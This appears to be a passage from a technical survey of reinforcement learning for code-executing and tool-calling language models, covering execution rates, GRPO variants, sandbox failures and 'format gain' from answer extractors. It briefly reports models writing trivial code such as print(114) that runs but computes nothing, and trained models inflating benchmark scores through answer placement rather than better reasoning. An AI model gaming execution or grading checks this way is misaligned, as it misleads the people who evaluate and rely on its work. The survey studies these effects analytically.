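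A failed call lowers the execution rate but can still help the model find a solution. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a 14-billion-parameter model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first program tried sequences of moves one after another and hit the time limit. The model identified the method as too slow and switched to A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising moves first. The second program found a solution and a third confirmed that it worked, for an execution rate of two in three.

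### Programs that run but compute the wrong thing

A program can also run and give a wrong result, like the earlier line with `n % 5 == 0`, which prints 28 instead of 114. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to predict what its code will do, which is a separate skill from writing code that runs.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained this skill directly in *ExecVerify*. They ran short programs, recorded every step, and rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for correctly predicting which line would run next, what value a variable would take and what the program would return. On the CRUXEval benchmark, the model predicted 61.0% of program outputs correctly before training and 85.6% after.

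They then trained the model to write programs, rewarding it according to the share of unit tests passed. The trained model averaged 57.1% on nine measures of code generation, compared with 53.9% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The first stage began with worked examples from a stronger model, which could account for some of the difference. But a version that used similar examples and rewarded only predictions of inputs and outputs reached 54.9%, so the questions about individual steps probably helped.

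Larger programs can run and still be wrong in more ways. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game that builds and starts normally, but whose character falls through a platform after jumping onto it. The paper's benchmark has 105 repair tasks in web, game, mobile and server software. GPT-6 Astra solved 11% of them on average when it could edit the code and run builds, tests and its own scripts, and 60% when it could also see and operate the application.

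Most of that gap came from tasks that required information shown only in the application or its materials, such as a drawing of connected gears, so it does not measure how often code that runs hides a bug. When the instructions and code specified the correct behavior, seeing the application made almost no difference on average. Even with full access, the strongest model failed four tasks in ten, although it could run the software as often as its budget allowed.

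### How execution changes during training

The amount of code the model writes is often the first thing to change. In *ToRL*, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with one call per problem, and the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. The execution rate also rose throughout training and was higher in responses with correct answers than in those with wrong ones.

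That last result doesn't show that crashes cause wrong answers. A hard problem needs a more complicated program, which is more likely to crash, and the model is also more likely to get the problem wrong for other reasons. Comparing right and wrong rollouts of the same problem would remove much of the effect of difficulty.

*ToRL*'s limit of one call probably also contributed to the improvement. A crash used up the model's only chance to run code, so it had to finish the problem in plain text. A crash therefore does more harm than it would to an agent that can try again, so even a reward based only on the final answer favors code that works the first time.

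*CoRT* allowed up to 15 calls and got different results. Li, Tang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For Prompt-Hint, DeepSeek-R1 solved problems after one general hint to use Python. For Hint-Engineering, people inserted hints into 30 solutions where the model started a tedious calculation by hand or doubted a result from Python. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each set of solutions, then used the examples it produced to fine-tune the small model. Both versions then went through GRPO on 1,000 problems that a model had solved only once in eight attempts.

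| Measure on AIME 2024 | Prompt-Hint | Hint-Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Execution rate during training | steady, near 78% | variable, with higher peaks |
| Code blocks per response | 1.9, rising to 2.7 | 4.4, falling to 3.5 |
| Accuracy before GRPO | 30.6% | 34.0% |
| Accuracy after GRPO | 43.1% | 41.0% |

The Prompt-Hint model gained more than 12 points in accuracy while its code failed about as often as before. Because it wrote more code, the number of working calls per response still rose, from about 1.5 to 2.1. The Hint-Engineering model improved while writing less code. A model's answers can therefore improve without a larger share of its code running, at least in a model that can retry.

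*CoRT* also tested an execution penalty, subtracting 0.1 from the reward if every call in the rollout failed. With the penalty, the best accuracy on AIME 2024 was 43.1% instead of 37.9% for Prompt-Hint, and 41.0% instead of 38.3% for Hint-Engineering. *ToRL*'s larger penalty for any failed code had brought no such gain, possibly because *CoRT*'s rule lets the model try something ambitious without a penalty as long as one call works. The evidence is weak, however, because these are the highest points of fluctuating curves on a test with 30 problems, where five points is one or two problems. A penalty of 0.5 led to a brief peak and then a sharp decline, but in a model with different fine-tuning.

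*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) started from general Qwen2.5 base models, which had seen no examples of tool use. It used PPO and Reinforce++, a related method without a value model, instead of GRPO. The share of responses with code fell at first and then rose well above its starting point. The paper attributes the dip to the models' early difficulty in writing usable code. The number of correct answers involving code rose with the reward during training.

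Even when the models could make many calls, over 90% of the correct responses that used code ran it only once. The paper suggests that early attempts at several calls earned little reward because the code was poor, so the models settled on a single effective call. Selection probably contributes too, because a model whose first program works often doesn't need a second. Correct answers will therefore tend to come from rollouts with a single call, whatever the model has learned about retrying.

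Allowing more calls still helped. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10.6% on seven benchmarks without a tool, 16.3% with up to four calls and 17.2% with up to 20. With a limit of two, it hardly used code and scored 10.3%. Models trained with more calls also benefited more from extra calls at test time. On the AIME problems, a model trained with eight calls scored more than ten points higher than one trained with two when both could make 16, but it could be slightly worse when both could make only one.

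### Why errors persist in correct rollouts

Shang and colleagues measured the share of calls that failed in rollouts that ended in a correct answer. Under ordinary GRPO, this share fell at first and then leveled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

They attribute this to the reward, which depended only on the final answer. Whenever the model recovers from faulty code and answers correctly, the update reinforces that code, as with the crashed call in the earlier group of eight.

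This may also explain why the errors fell before leveling off. Crashes probably led to wrong answers more often early in training, before the model got better at repairing its code.

These errors need not reduce accuracy if the model always recovers, but every repair uses tokens, and Shang and colleagues initially limited responses to 8,000 tokens. They argue that the model wasted much of its reasoning on faulty code. They call the error messages "environment noise", which is slightly misleading because most of the errors come from the model's own code and the environment reports them correctly.

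### Training on the cleanest successes

Shang and colleagues left the reward unchanged and instead changed which rollouts the model learns from. Their method, GRPO-RoC (for "resample on correct"), generates 32 rollouts for each problem and keeps 16. It keeps half of the wrong rollouts, chosen at random, and half of the correct ones, with a preference for those that have few errors. For this it gives every correct rollout a penalty score, the sum of an error ratio and a format term:

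p_err = failed calls / all calls, or 0.5 if the rollout made no calls

p_format = min(1, (answer blocks − 1) / turns), or 1 if there is no answer block

The chance of keeping a correct rollout is inversely proportional to this score. A rollout with one failed call out of four and a single answer block scores 0.25. Answering twice in five turns adds 0.2 to the score. A rollout with no errors scores 0, and inverse weighting taken literally would give it infinite weight, so error-free rollouts should almost always be chosen first.

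Assigning a value of 0.5 to rollouts without tool calls encourages tool use. A rollout that solves the problem by reasoning alone is less likely to be kept than one with four calls, one of which crashed. Some of the growth in code use under this method may therefore be due to the selection rule rather than the usefulness of code.

GRPO-RoC discourages errors by selecting which rollouts to train on. Suppose 16 of the 32 rollouts are correct and 16 are wrong, and four of each contain a crash. Correct rollouts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If GRPO used all 32, the advantages of the rollouts with crashes would sum to 4 − 4 = 0. GRPO-RoC can keep eight correct rollouts without crashes, while the eight wrong ones it keeps will include two with crashes on average. The sum is then 0 − 2 = −2, so the update makes crashes less likely. Keeping half of each kind also preserves the group's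 success rate, so the advantages don't change.

GRPO-RoC has no effect in a group where every answer is wrong, because all the rewards are zero. An execution penalty could favor trivial code in such a group, and GRPO-RoC avoids that risk. It also has no effect when every answer is correct, even if some rollouts crashed repeatedly.

With GRPO-RoC, the share of failed calls in correct rollouts kept falling instead of leveling off. In a 300-step comparison with ordinary GRPO, GRPO-RoC was more accurate on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 throughout and produced much shorter responses.

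The comparison is uneven because the GRPO baseline generated 16 rollouts per problem and GRPO-RoC generated 32, which gave GRPO-RoC more chances to find a correct solution to a hard problem. The extra rollouts probably don't explain the whole difference, since doubling them added only half a point in Kang and colleagues' experiments. A baseline that also generated 32 rollouts and kept 16 at random would have shown how much they contributed.

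Selecting correct rollouts by their form can also hurt performance. When Shang and colleagues favored correct rollouts without repeated phrases, the model's scores fell. Some of the repetition was useful, as when the model made two similar calls with different inputs to check a result. Selecting by error ratio could have a similar flaw if it removes rollouts in which a failed experiment led to the solution.

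### Learning to recover from an error

GRPO-RoC makes errors rarer, but it also removes many of the rollouts in which the model recovered from one. This matters less for short mathematical programs, where careful coding can prevent most crashes. An agent that works with files, databases or other services will run into errors it could not have predicted, and it has to be able to recover from them.

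In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from failed calls in tasks that involve function calling over several turns, not Python programs. They define the error recovery rate as the share of tasks with at least one failed call that the model eventually completes. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, Qwen3-8B without this training recovered about 20% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 50%. Small models often repeated the same invalid call until the conversation broke down.

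Fission-GRPO begins with an ordinary GRPO update. It then takes the rollouts with wrong calls, adds an error message after each wrong call, and has the model continue from there several times. The wrong call stays in the text, so the model has to respond to it. The continuations form a new group, and their advantages are computed within that group. AXPO, the method of Kang and colleagues, also starts new attempts partway through a rollout, but it deletes the bad call and lets the model write another.

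For a format error, the program writes the message from fixed rules. For other errors, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B writes it after comparing the call with the correct one. Qwen3-32B writes only the message, and the reward still comes from comparing the new calls with an answer key. The most recent errors go first, because older ones may no longer be typical of the model being trained.

The table gives the accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, including a version that always uses the same general error message.

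| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Fission-GRPO, same message every time | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
| Fission-GRPO, specific messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

Compared with GRPO, Fission-GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's recovery rate by 5.7 points and the share of tasks completed without any error by 1.75 points, so the improvement came mainly from recovery. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since GRPO scored 41.8% and Fission-GRPO 46.8% after 432 updates each.

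Most of the gain depended on specific messages. With the general message, the method added about one point or less to GRPO, and the specific messages added about three more. The model that wrote the specific messages could see the correct call, so it might have revealed the answer in them. Two people checked 100 messages and judged that 96% did not reveal it.

The training flags any call that doesn't fully match the answer key, including some that a real service would accept. For example, if an agent books a flight for the wrong date, the booking system reports success. The model therefore learns to respond to warnings that it may not get in real use, so the method probably helps most with errors that the environment reports.

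Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments for repository agents that deliberately include missing dependencies, temporary command failures, incomplete outputs and noisy logs. These are meant to teach the model to keep investigating after an error instead of stopping.

### Whether the model is just writing simpler code

An execution rate can rise because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it attempts easier programs. Suppose simple programs run 95% of the time and complex ones 70%. If half of the model's programs are simple, its execution rate is 82.5%. If the share of simple programs grows to 80%, the rate rises to 90%, even though the model is no better at writing either kind.

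In the extreme case, the model works out the answer in words and then writes a program such as `print(114)`, which always runs but contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues note that code from language models often degenerates into scripts like this, which contain the results of written reasoning instead of computing anything. Li and colleagues suspected that *ToRL*'s execution penalty encouraged overly simple code, a milder version of the same problem.

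Published results give only indirect evidence about whether fewer execution errors reflect better programming. In *ToRL*, a growing share of the code came before the final answer, where it could affect the result. Under GRPO-RoC, errors fell and accuracy was higher than with GRPO, so it is unlikely that the model switched to trivial code at the expense of accuracy. But it may still have moved difficult steps from its code into its written reasoning, and an overall execution rate is not enough to tell that apart from better programming.

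A more direct test would keep the problems fixed and collect programs from several points in training. Researchers could group the programs by complexity, using length, number of loops and running time, then compare execution rates within each group over training. If the overall rate rises but the rates within each group stay flat, the model has mostly switched to simpler code.

Researchers could also test whether the model depends on the output by hiding the result after the program runs and letting the model continue. If it gives the same correct answer almost as often, it depends little on the output. Replacing the result with a wrong number is a less clear test, because a model that checks the result may correct the error.

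For a third kind of check, Li, Tang and colleagues in *CoRT* used another language model to classify each piece of code as calculating something new or verifying something the agent had already worked out in words. Verification made up more than two thirds of the code in their 32-billion-parameter Prompt-Hint model and about half in the Hint-Engineering model. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning, but repeating the classification at several points in a GRPO run would show whether training shifts the agent toward code that only repeats its reasoning.

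### When the sandbox fails

Some calls fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an overloaded server, a dropped connection or a container that doesn't start. Large training runs put heavy demands on the sandbox. In Shang and colleagues' training, a single step could involve 45,000 calls. Running them directly in a local Python interpreter would overwhelm the CPUs and leave the GPUs idle, so the researchers built a separate service that spreads the calls across the training cluster's CPUs and returns results in 0.3 seconds on average.

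If the sandbox fails and the program gives the rollout a reward of zero, GRPO treats the rollout like a wrong answer. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task would have been correct, but the sandbox fails during one of them. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so the update discourages what the model wrote in the rollout that failed. Without the fault, all eight advantages would have been zero.

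Leaving the failed rollout out of the update doesn't change the other seven rollouts' advantages of +0.38 if its zero still counts toward the group's average. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents in remote sandboxes, therefore removes rollouts with explicit sandbox failures before computing the advantages. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains Qwen3-14B to operate simulated everyday apps by writing Python, also leaves rollouts with such faults out of the loss.

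*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that false zeros are related to what the agent does, so they push training in a particular direction, whereas random faults would mostly make it noisier. For instance, an agent that runs a project's full test suite uses more memory than one that guesses at a fix. If the sandbox stops the first agent for exceeding a memory limit and the reward is zero, the update discourages testing. Audits of the paper's training environments led to fixes in 49 code repositories for failures that ended whole sessions, such as stalled servers and memory limits.

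Discarding every failed rollout would remove the penalty for failures the model causes itself. When Shang and colleagues discarded rollouts that exceeded the length limit instead of counting them as wrong, the share of overlong rollouts increased. They suspect that many contained repetitive text, which was no longer penalized. By the same logic, training should penalize the model for an infinite loop but not for a lost connection.

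Timeouts are the hardest errors to trace to a cause, since slow code and a busy server can look identical. Running the same code again on an idle machine would usually distinguish the two. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time would also help, because a program waiting in a queue uses almost no processor time.

A rejected tool call can be the system's fault. *ClawGym II* found that a parser occasionally cut off a correct call because it read the output while the model was still writing. Its developers fixed this by waiting until the turn ended and then parsing the complete text once.

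Repository environments can fail less visibly when a script finishes with a success code even though the intended tests never ran, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*. Kuaishou's system accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and their results are the same each time. With templates and a library of earlier solutions, the system's automated builder succeeds for 57.2% of projects, up from 16.5%.

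Evaluations of current agents suggest that infrastructure failures are common on long tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of the original trials because of infrastructure errors. Among the rest, the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted wrong answers. The benchmark still tested whatever timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8% of those attempts passed. A training program that gave every timeout a reward of zero would have marked these correct solutions as failures.

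*SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software projects, examined 746 failed trials. The agent was clearly responsible for 526 of them, and in 73% of those it had either submitted code that didn't work or run out of time. The cause was unclear in 79 trials. In the remaining 141, the system crashed before the agent took its first step.

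## Final answers: how much of a gain is writing the answer where the grader looks

Training can raise a score just by teaching the model to put answers it already got right where the answer extractor looks. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the gain in several published models came from this. The share ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the models, the benchmark and the extractor.

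### How an extractor turns text into a score

An answer extractor usually searches the model's text for a fixed list of patterns, takes the first or last match, and removes clutter such as dollar signs and spaces before the grader compares the result with the answer key. Suppose four rollouts of the earlier counting problem all reach the right answer, 114, but end differently. The table shows their scores under three simple rules, each similar to one in public evaluation code.

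| End of the response | Last box | Text after "Answer:" | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{114}` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer: 114 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| So there are 114 such integers. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| So 114 of the integers from 1 to 1000 qualify. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last-number rule is the most lenient, but in the final row it takes 1000 as the answer. It can also credit a number that the model did not present as its answer.

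Extractors also differ in what they do when nothing matches. Most return nothing, which counts as a wrong answer. The extractor in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open training project, returns the whole response. Lyu scored multiple-choice questions by the first character of whatever the extractor returned, so an unboxed response beginning with "Answer" counted as option A.

Such details can change how models rank. A public leaderboard for open models used to require answers in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring all 3,751 models with a more flexible program raised the average score on hard mathematics problems by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes that the old program could not read.

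Whether training seems to help can depend on the scorer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes three ways of scoring the same responses from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model got 18.6% when the scorer accepted only text after "Answer:", 78.2% when it also accepted a box, and 96.4% with a program that also treated 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The researchers then trained the model to write shorter solutions, using a method other than RLVR. Its score rose by 66 points under the strictest scorer and fell by 3 points under the most flexible one. Most of that loss disappeared when the flexible scorer also read the "Answer:" line, so the model's answers had barely changed.

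### Format gain and format share

Lyu studied pairs of published models, each a base model and a version its developers had trained from it with RLVR alone. Both models in each pair answered the same questions, and Lyu scored the stored outputs with several extractors.

One question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, is about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives option B (5 m/s) in an ordinary sentence. The trained model, from the open release SimpleRL-Zoo, puts the letter in a box, `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers credits only the trained model.

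To separate such cases from real improvement, Lyu wrote a *fixed extractor* that applies the same broad rules to both models. It looks for a letter in a box, then after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the answer counts as wrong. The definitions are

reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, using a public extractor

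fixed-extractor gain = the same difference, using the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points with a box-only extractor, while the gain with the fixed extractor was 9.8 points. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

Lyu repeated this on ARC-Challenge, MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version). The training was on mathematics, so developers often take gains on these benchmarks as evidence that it transfers to other subjects. Lyu used two prompts, one of which asked for the answer in a box, and four public extractors that can read multiple-choice answers.

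The main result covers the 46 combinations of model pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor that had a clear reported gain and enough readable answers from both models. They come from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all from the SimpleRL releases. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, and the fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

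This gain came from the trained models putting their answers in a box more often. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 27% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. Nearly all the other base-model answers appeared in ordinary text. The difference was larger (35% against 82%) on questions where neither model reached the length limit, so cut-off responses do not explain it.

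Since Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the key or knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. With their readings in place of the extractor's, the format share was 77%. The readings matched the extractor's on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found a letter. The readers also found answers in about a tenth of all responses where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. No person has checked the readings, and the sample is too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ.

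### Where the format share is high and where it vanishes

The format share depends heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Format share |
|---|---|
| Four 7B pairs, multiple choice outside mathematics | 82% |
| The same, only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| The same, only the prompt that doesn't | 86% |
| The same, with language models as readers | 77% |
| The same, only the extractor that also reads letters in ordinary text | 56% |
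| A 32B pair, multiple choice outside mathematics | 2% |
| Three 7B pairs, free-form mathematics, box-only extractors | 1% |

Two extractors that read only the last box account for 89% of the reported gain used to calculate the 82% figure. Lyu chose to use them on these benchmarks, although the projects they come from don't use them there. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor also looks for letters in ordinary text, so it misses fewer of the base models' answers and gives a lower format share.

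On the ARC-Challenge outputs, the gain is only 1.0 point when measured with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those. The base model had often written out its chosen option on a line of its own. The language-model readers scored both models at 90% on a sample of 80 questions. The 9.8-point gain therefore overstates the improvement in answers, which may have been close to zero.

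The 82% is also weak evidence of how much of SimpleRL's published gains comes from format, because its developers used their own prompt and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code. They reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. With the prompt that asked for a box, Lyu's outputs score 53.6% before training and 57.4% after with the fixed extractor, or 24.0% and 55.8% with a box-only one. The trained model's three scores are within two points of one another, but the base model's differ by almost 30, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how the base model is prompted and scored.

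The larger pair was Qwen2.5-32B and the model that the *DAPO* project trained from it. The gain measured with the fixed extractor was almost as large as the gain measured with the public extractors. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32-billion-parameter base model used one in 99% of its responses, compared with 42% for the smaller base models, so training could barely increase its use of boxes. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that the main result would be limited to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer if the format share was below 40%. However, this pair also differs from the others in its training method and developer, so size may not explain the different result.

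Other evidence suggests that size does matter, and that larger models are better at following an unfamiliar format request. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues asked four Qwen3 models to write their answers after "Answer:", although the models had learned to put them in boxes. An extractor that read only the requested line missed correct boxed answers in 18.1% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses and 2.7% of the 32-billion-parameter model's.

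On the free-form mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the readable responses from both base and trained models contained a boxed answer. Because the base models already used boxes, a box-only extractor and the fixed extractor gave nearly identical gains. The measured improvement in mathematics, the subject of training, was therefore a real improvement in answers.

A fixed extractor can also underestimate a trained model. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers away from the places the extractor checks, and the trained model scored 19 points below its base model. Among responses where the extractor found an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model.

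### When the required format is unfamiliar

Format gain can also be large in mathematics if training requires an unfamiliar format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, used GRPO to train several models on GSM8K and required the answer after four hash marks. They measured strict accuracy, which counts only an answer after that marker, and lenient accuracy, which uses the last number in the response if no answer follows the marker.

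Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, a gain of 64.3 points. Its lenient accuracy rose by only 4.6 points, and the other 59.7 points came from closing the gap between the two measures. For the 7-billion-parameter version, strict accuracy rose from 77.7% to 91.6%, while lenient accuracy did not improve.

People also checked a sample of the answers and estimated the smaller model's real gain at 2 to 5 points. The interval ran from −27 to +30, so the check does not establish that the model's answers improved, but it does show that the strict gain exceeded the real gain by at least 34 points.

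Changing the required marker confirms that the gain depends on how familiar the model is with the format. When Chang and colleagues asked for and rewarded a box instead of hash marks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain under strict grading fell from 69 points to 7, because it already used boxes reliably. SmolLM2, a small model that used neither format reliably, gained about 30 points with either marker.

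Much of the format gain could therefore be predicted before training. It cannot exceed the share of the starting model's responses that contain a right answer the extractor misses. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 rollouts reached the right answer but only 50 boxed it, so the limit was 20 points. Clearer instructions also reduce the possible gain. A reworded prompt raised the untrained model's strict accuracy from 11.1% to 54.4%, which left a gain of 20 points instead of 64.

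### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same shift in the model's internal activity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared in a box or an answer tag.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, 1,536 in this model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild such a list from a few entries in a large dictionary, here 32 out of 12,288. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text where it is most active. One feature might respond to plus and minus signs, and another to the start of a new paragraph.

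Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on data from the untrained model and all the later checkpoints, so they could follow the same feature through 600 steps of training. Autoencoders trained separately on different checkpoints have dictionaries whose entries don't correspond.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity occurred in the first 50 steps.

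After training on GSM8K, strict accuracy on that benchmark rose by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5. On MATH-500, the gains were 13 and 3 points.

To test whether the strengthened features cause this effect, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the untrained model's internal state while it generated text. This technique, called steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

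| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with a box or tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training on all three measures, within their margins of error. Steering in random directions did not, and steering too strongly ruined the output. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered about 80% of the gain, but in these figures the steered model scores slightly higher than the trained one.

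Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of responses with a box or tag. If the untrained model had kept its lenient accuracy of 27.5% but used a box or tag as often as the trained model (53.3% of responses), its strict accuracy would have been about 0.275 × 0.533 = 14.7%. That increase would be about 9.7 of the 12.5 points between the untrained model's 5.0% and the trained model's 17.5%.

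Longer training produced larger gains. The short run had leveled off because its learning rate was shrinking, so Du and colleagues continued from that point for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408, and the share of responses with a box or tag from 0.108 to 0.983. The starting figures match the untrained model, so these gains probably include the short run as well as the extra steps. About 11 of the 36 points of strict gain came from better answers. By the end, strict and lenient accuracy were equal, so further gains could come only from getting more problems right.

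In other tests in the paper, training also changed more than the format. Switching off features that seem to support arithmetic lowered the trained model's lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, showing the untrained model a few worked examples raised its score from 39.6% to 74.8%, about as high as training did (76.0%). On the harder MATH-500, the examples helped much less than training, raising the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training.

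Du and colleagues also tested whether the untrained model could already solve the problems it seemed to gain from training. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and got right after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. For these problems, training made correct solutions that the model could already produce more frequent. This is a small sample from an easy benchmark, and harder problems could give a different result.

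The steering results come from one small model. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, the strengthened features also responded to formatting, but the tests that switched features off were inconclusive.

### Finished solutions look like good reasoning

One case in Lyu's pilot experiments is hard to classify as format or skill. With a different prompt, the format share for one pair of models on MMLU fell to 31%. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Among readable responses, their accuracy was about equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the fixed-extractor gain therefore came from stating an answer at all, which matters to a user but is weak evidence of better reasoning.

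The same problem affects researchers who compare high- and low-reward rollouts to learn what good reasoning looks like. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward texts from a public collection of GRPO outputs. Some of its features separated the two groups well, which might look like a discovery about reasoning.

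However, the groups differed in visible ways. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for the high-reward texts and 453 for the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section had a closing tag and whether there was a box reached an AUC of 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on texts not used to train it.

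Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound, because much of the difference between the groups is whether the model finished its solution. Finishing is probably linked to reward partly because a verifier rarely rewards a text without a readable answer. It is also related to reasoning well, because a model that gets lost in a hard problem is less likely to finish. The word-based classifier scored just as well without digits and formatting words, so it may have been recognizing types of problems that the model found easy.

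These were small, single experiments, and the estimate of 0.70 is imprecise. They still suggest a precaution when comparing high- and low-reward attempts at the same problem: including only attempts that end with a readable answer, because any remaining difference is better evidence about reasoning.

### Whether readable answers count as progress

A format gain is arguably still a gain, because an answer that another program can't read is as useless to it as a wrong one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, likewise argue that producing answers more reliably is meaningful progress, even if the model could already reach them. They also found that 41% to 50% of the gain from training remained when the models they tested got a shared prompt, so formatting did not explain all of it.

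This is a good reason to count format as part of a product's reliability, but it is not evidence that training on mathematics made a model better at science questions. The format gain also disappears if the user's software can already read both styles of answer, and rewriting a prompt or an extractor is much cheaper than reinforcement learning.

Some evidence also suggests that training on one format can make a model less reliable in others. When asked to put its answer after four hash marks, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 95% of responses before training. Chang and colleagues then trained it in five separate runs with a reward for boxed answers. In four runs, the share of responses that used hash marks when asked fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost all the failures used a box instead. In the fifth, the share rose by 2.5 points. The earlier function-calling models that learned one call syntax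 and failed with another had a similar problem, though they learned from supervised examples.

A model can follow the required format and still put the wrong value in it. When one of the models trained to use hash marks was also tested on 500 competition problems, 67 of its responses gave the correct answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hash marks. Software that reads only the requested field would get the wrong answer from these responses. In one case, the model worked out −50 and reported 50.

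Neither problem is inevitable. Chang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, another open model, with JSON and XML formats that it already followed more than 97% of the time. Training it on one format caused almost no interference with the other. Worse performance on other formats may not matter to a developer who controls both the model and the program that reads its answers. It matters more for a general-purpose model, whose users will ask for many formats.

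### What carries over to tool-using agents

None of these studies used agents that call tools. Their models wrote a solution in one pass, without running code, so the 82% and the other shares should not be applied to code agents.

However, the final step is often the same. *ToRL*'s interpreter agents have to put their answers in a box, and the prompt in *ToolOPD* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, specifies that the final answer go inside a tag with no explanation. Developers can therefore apply Lyu's method to stored rollouts by scoring the first and last checkpoints with both the training extractor and a broader one. They can also measure the extraction rate before training to see how large a format gain is possible. *ToRL* started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which already box most of their answers to mathematics problems, so probably little of its gain came from format. The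 format gain could be larger for a model that has to learn an unfamiliar answer tag.

The extractor should search only the text the model wrote. If the sandbox prints 114 and the model stops without stating an answer, a lenient extractor that searches the whole rollout would count that output as the model's answer.

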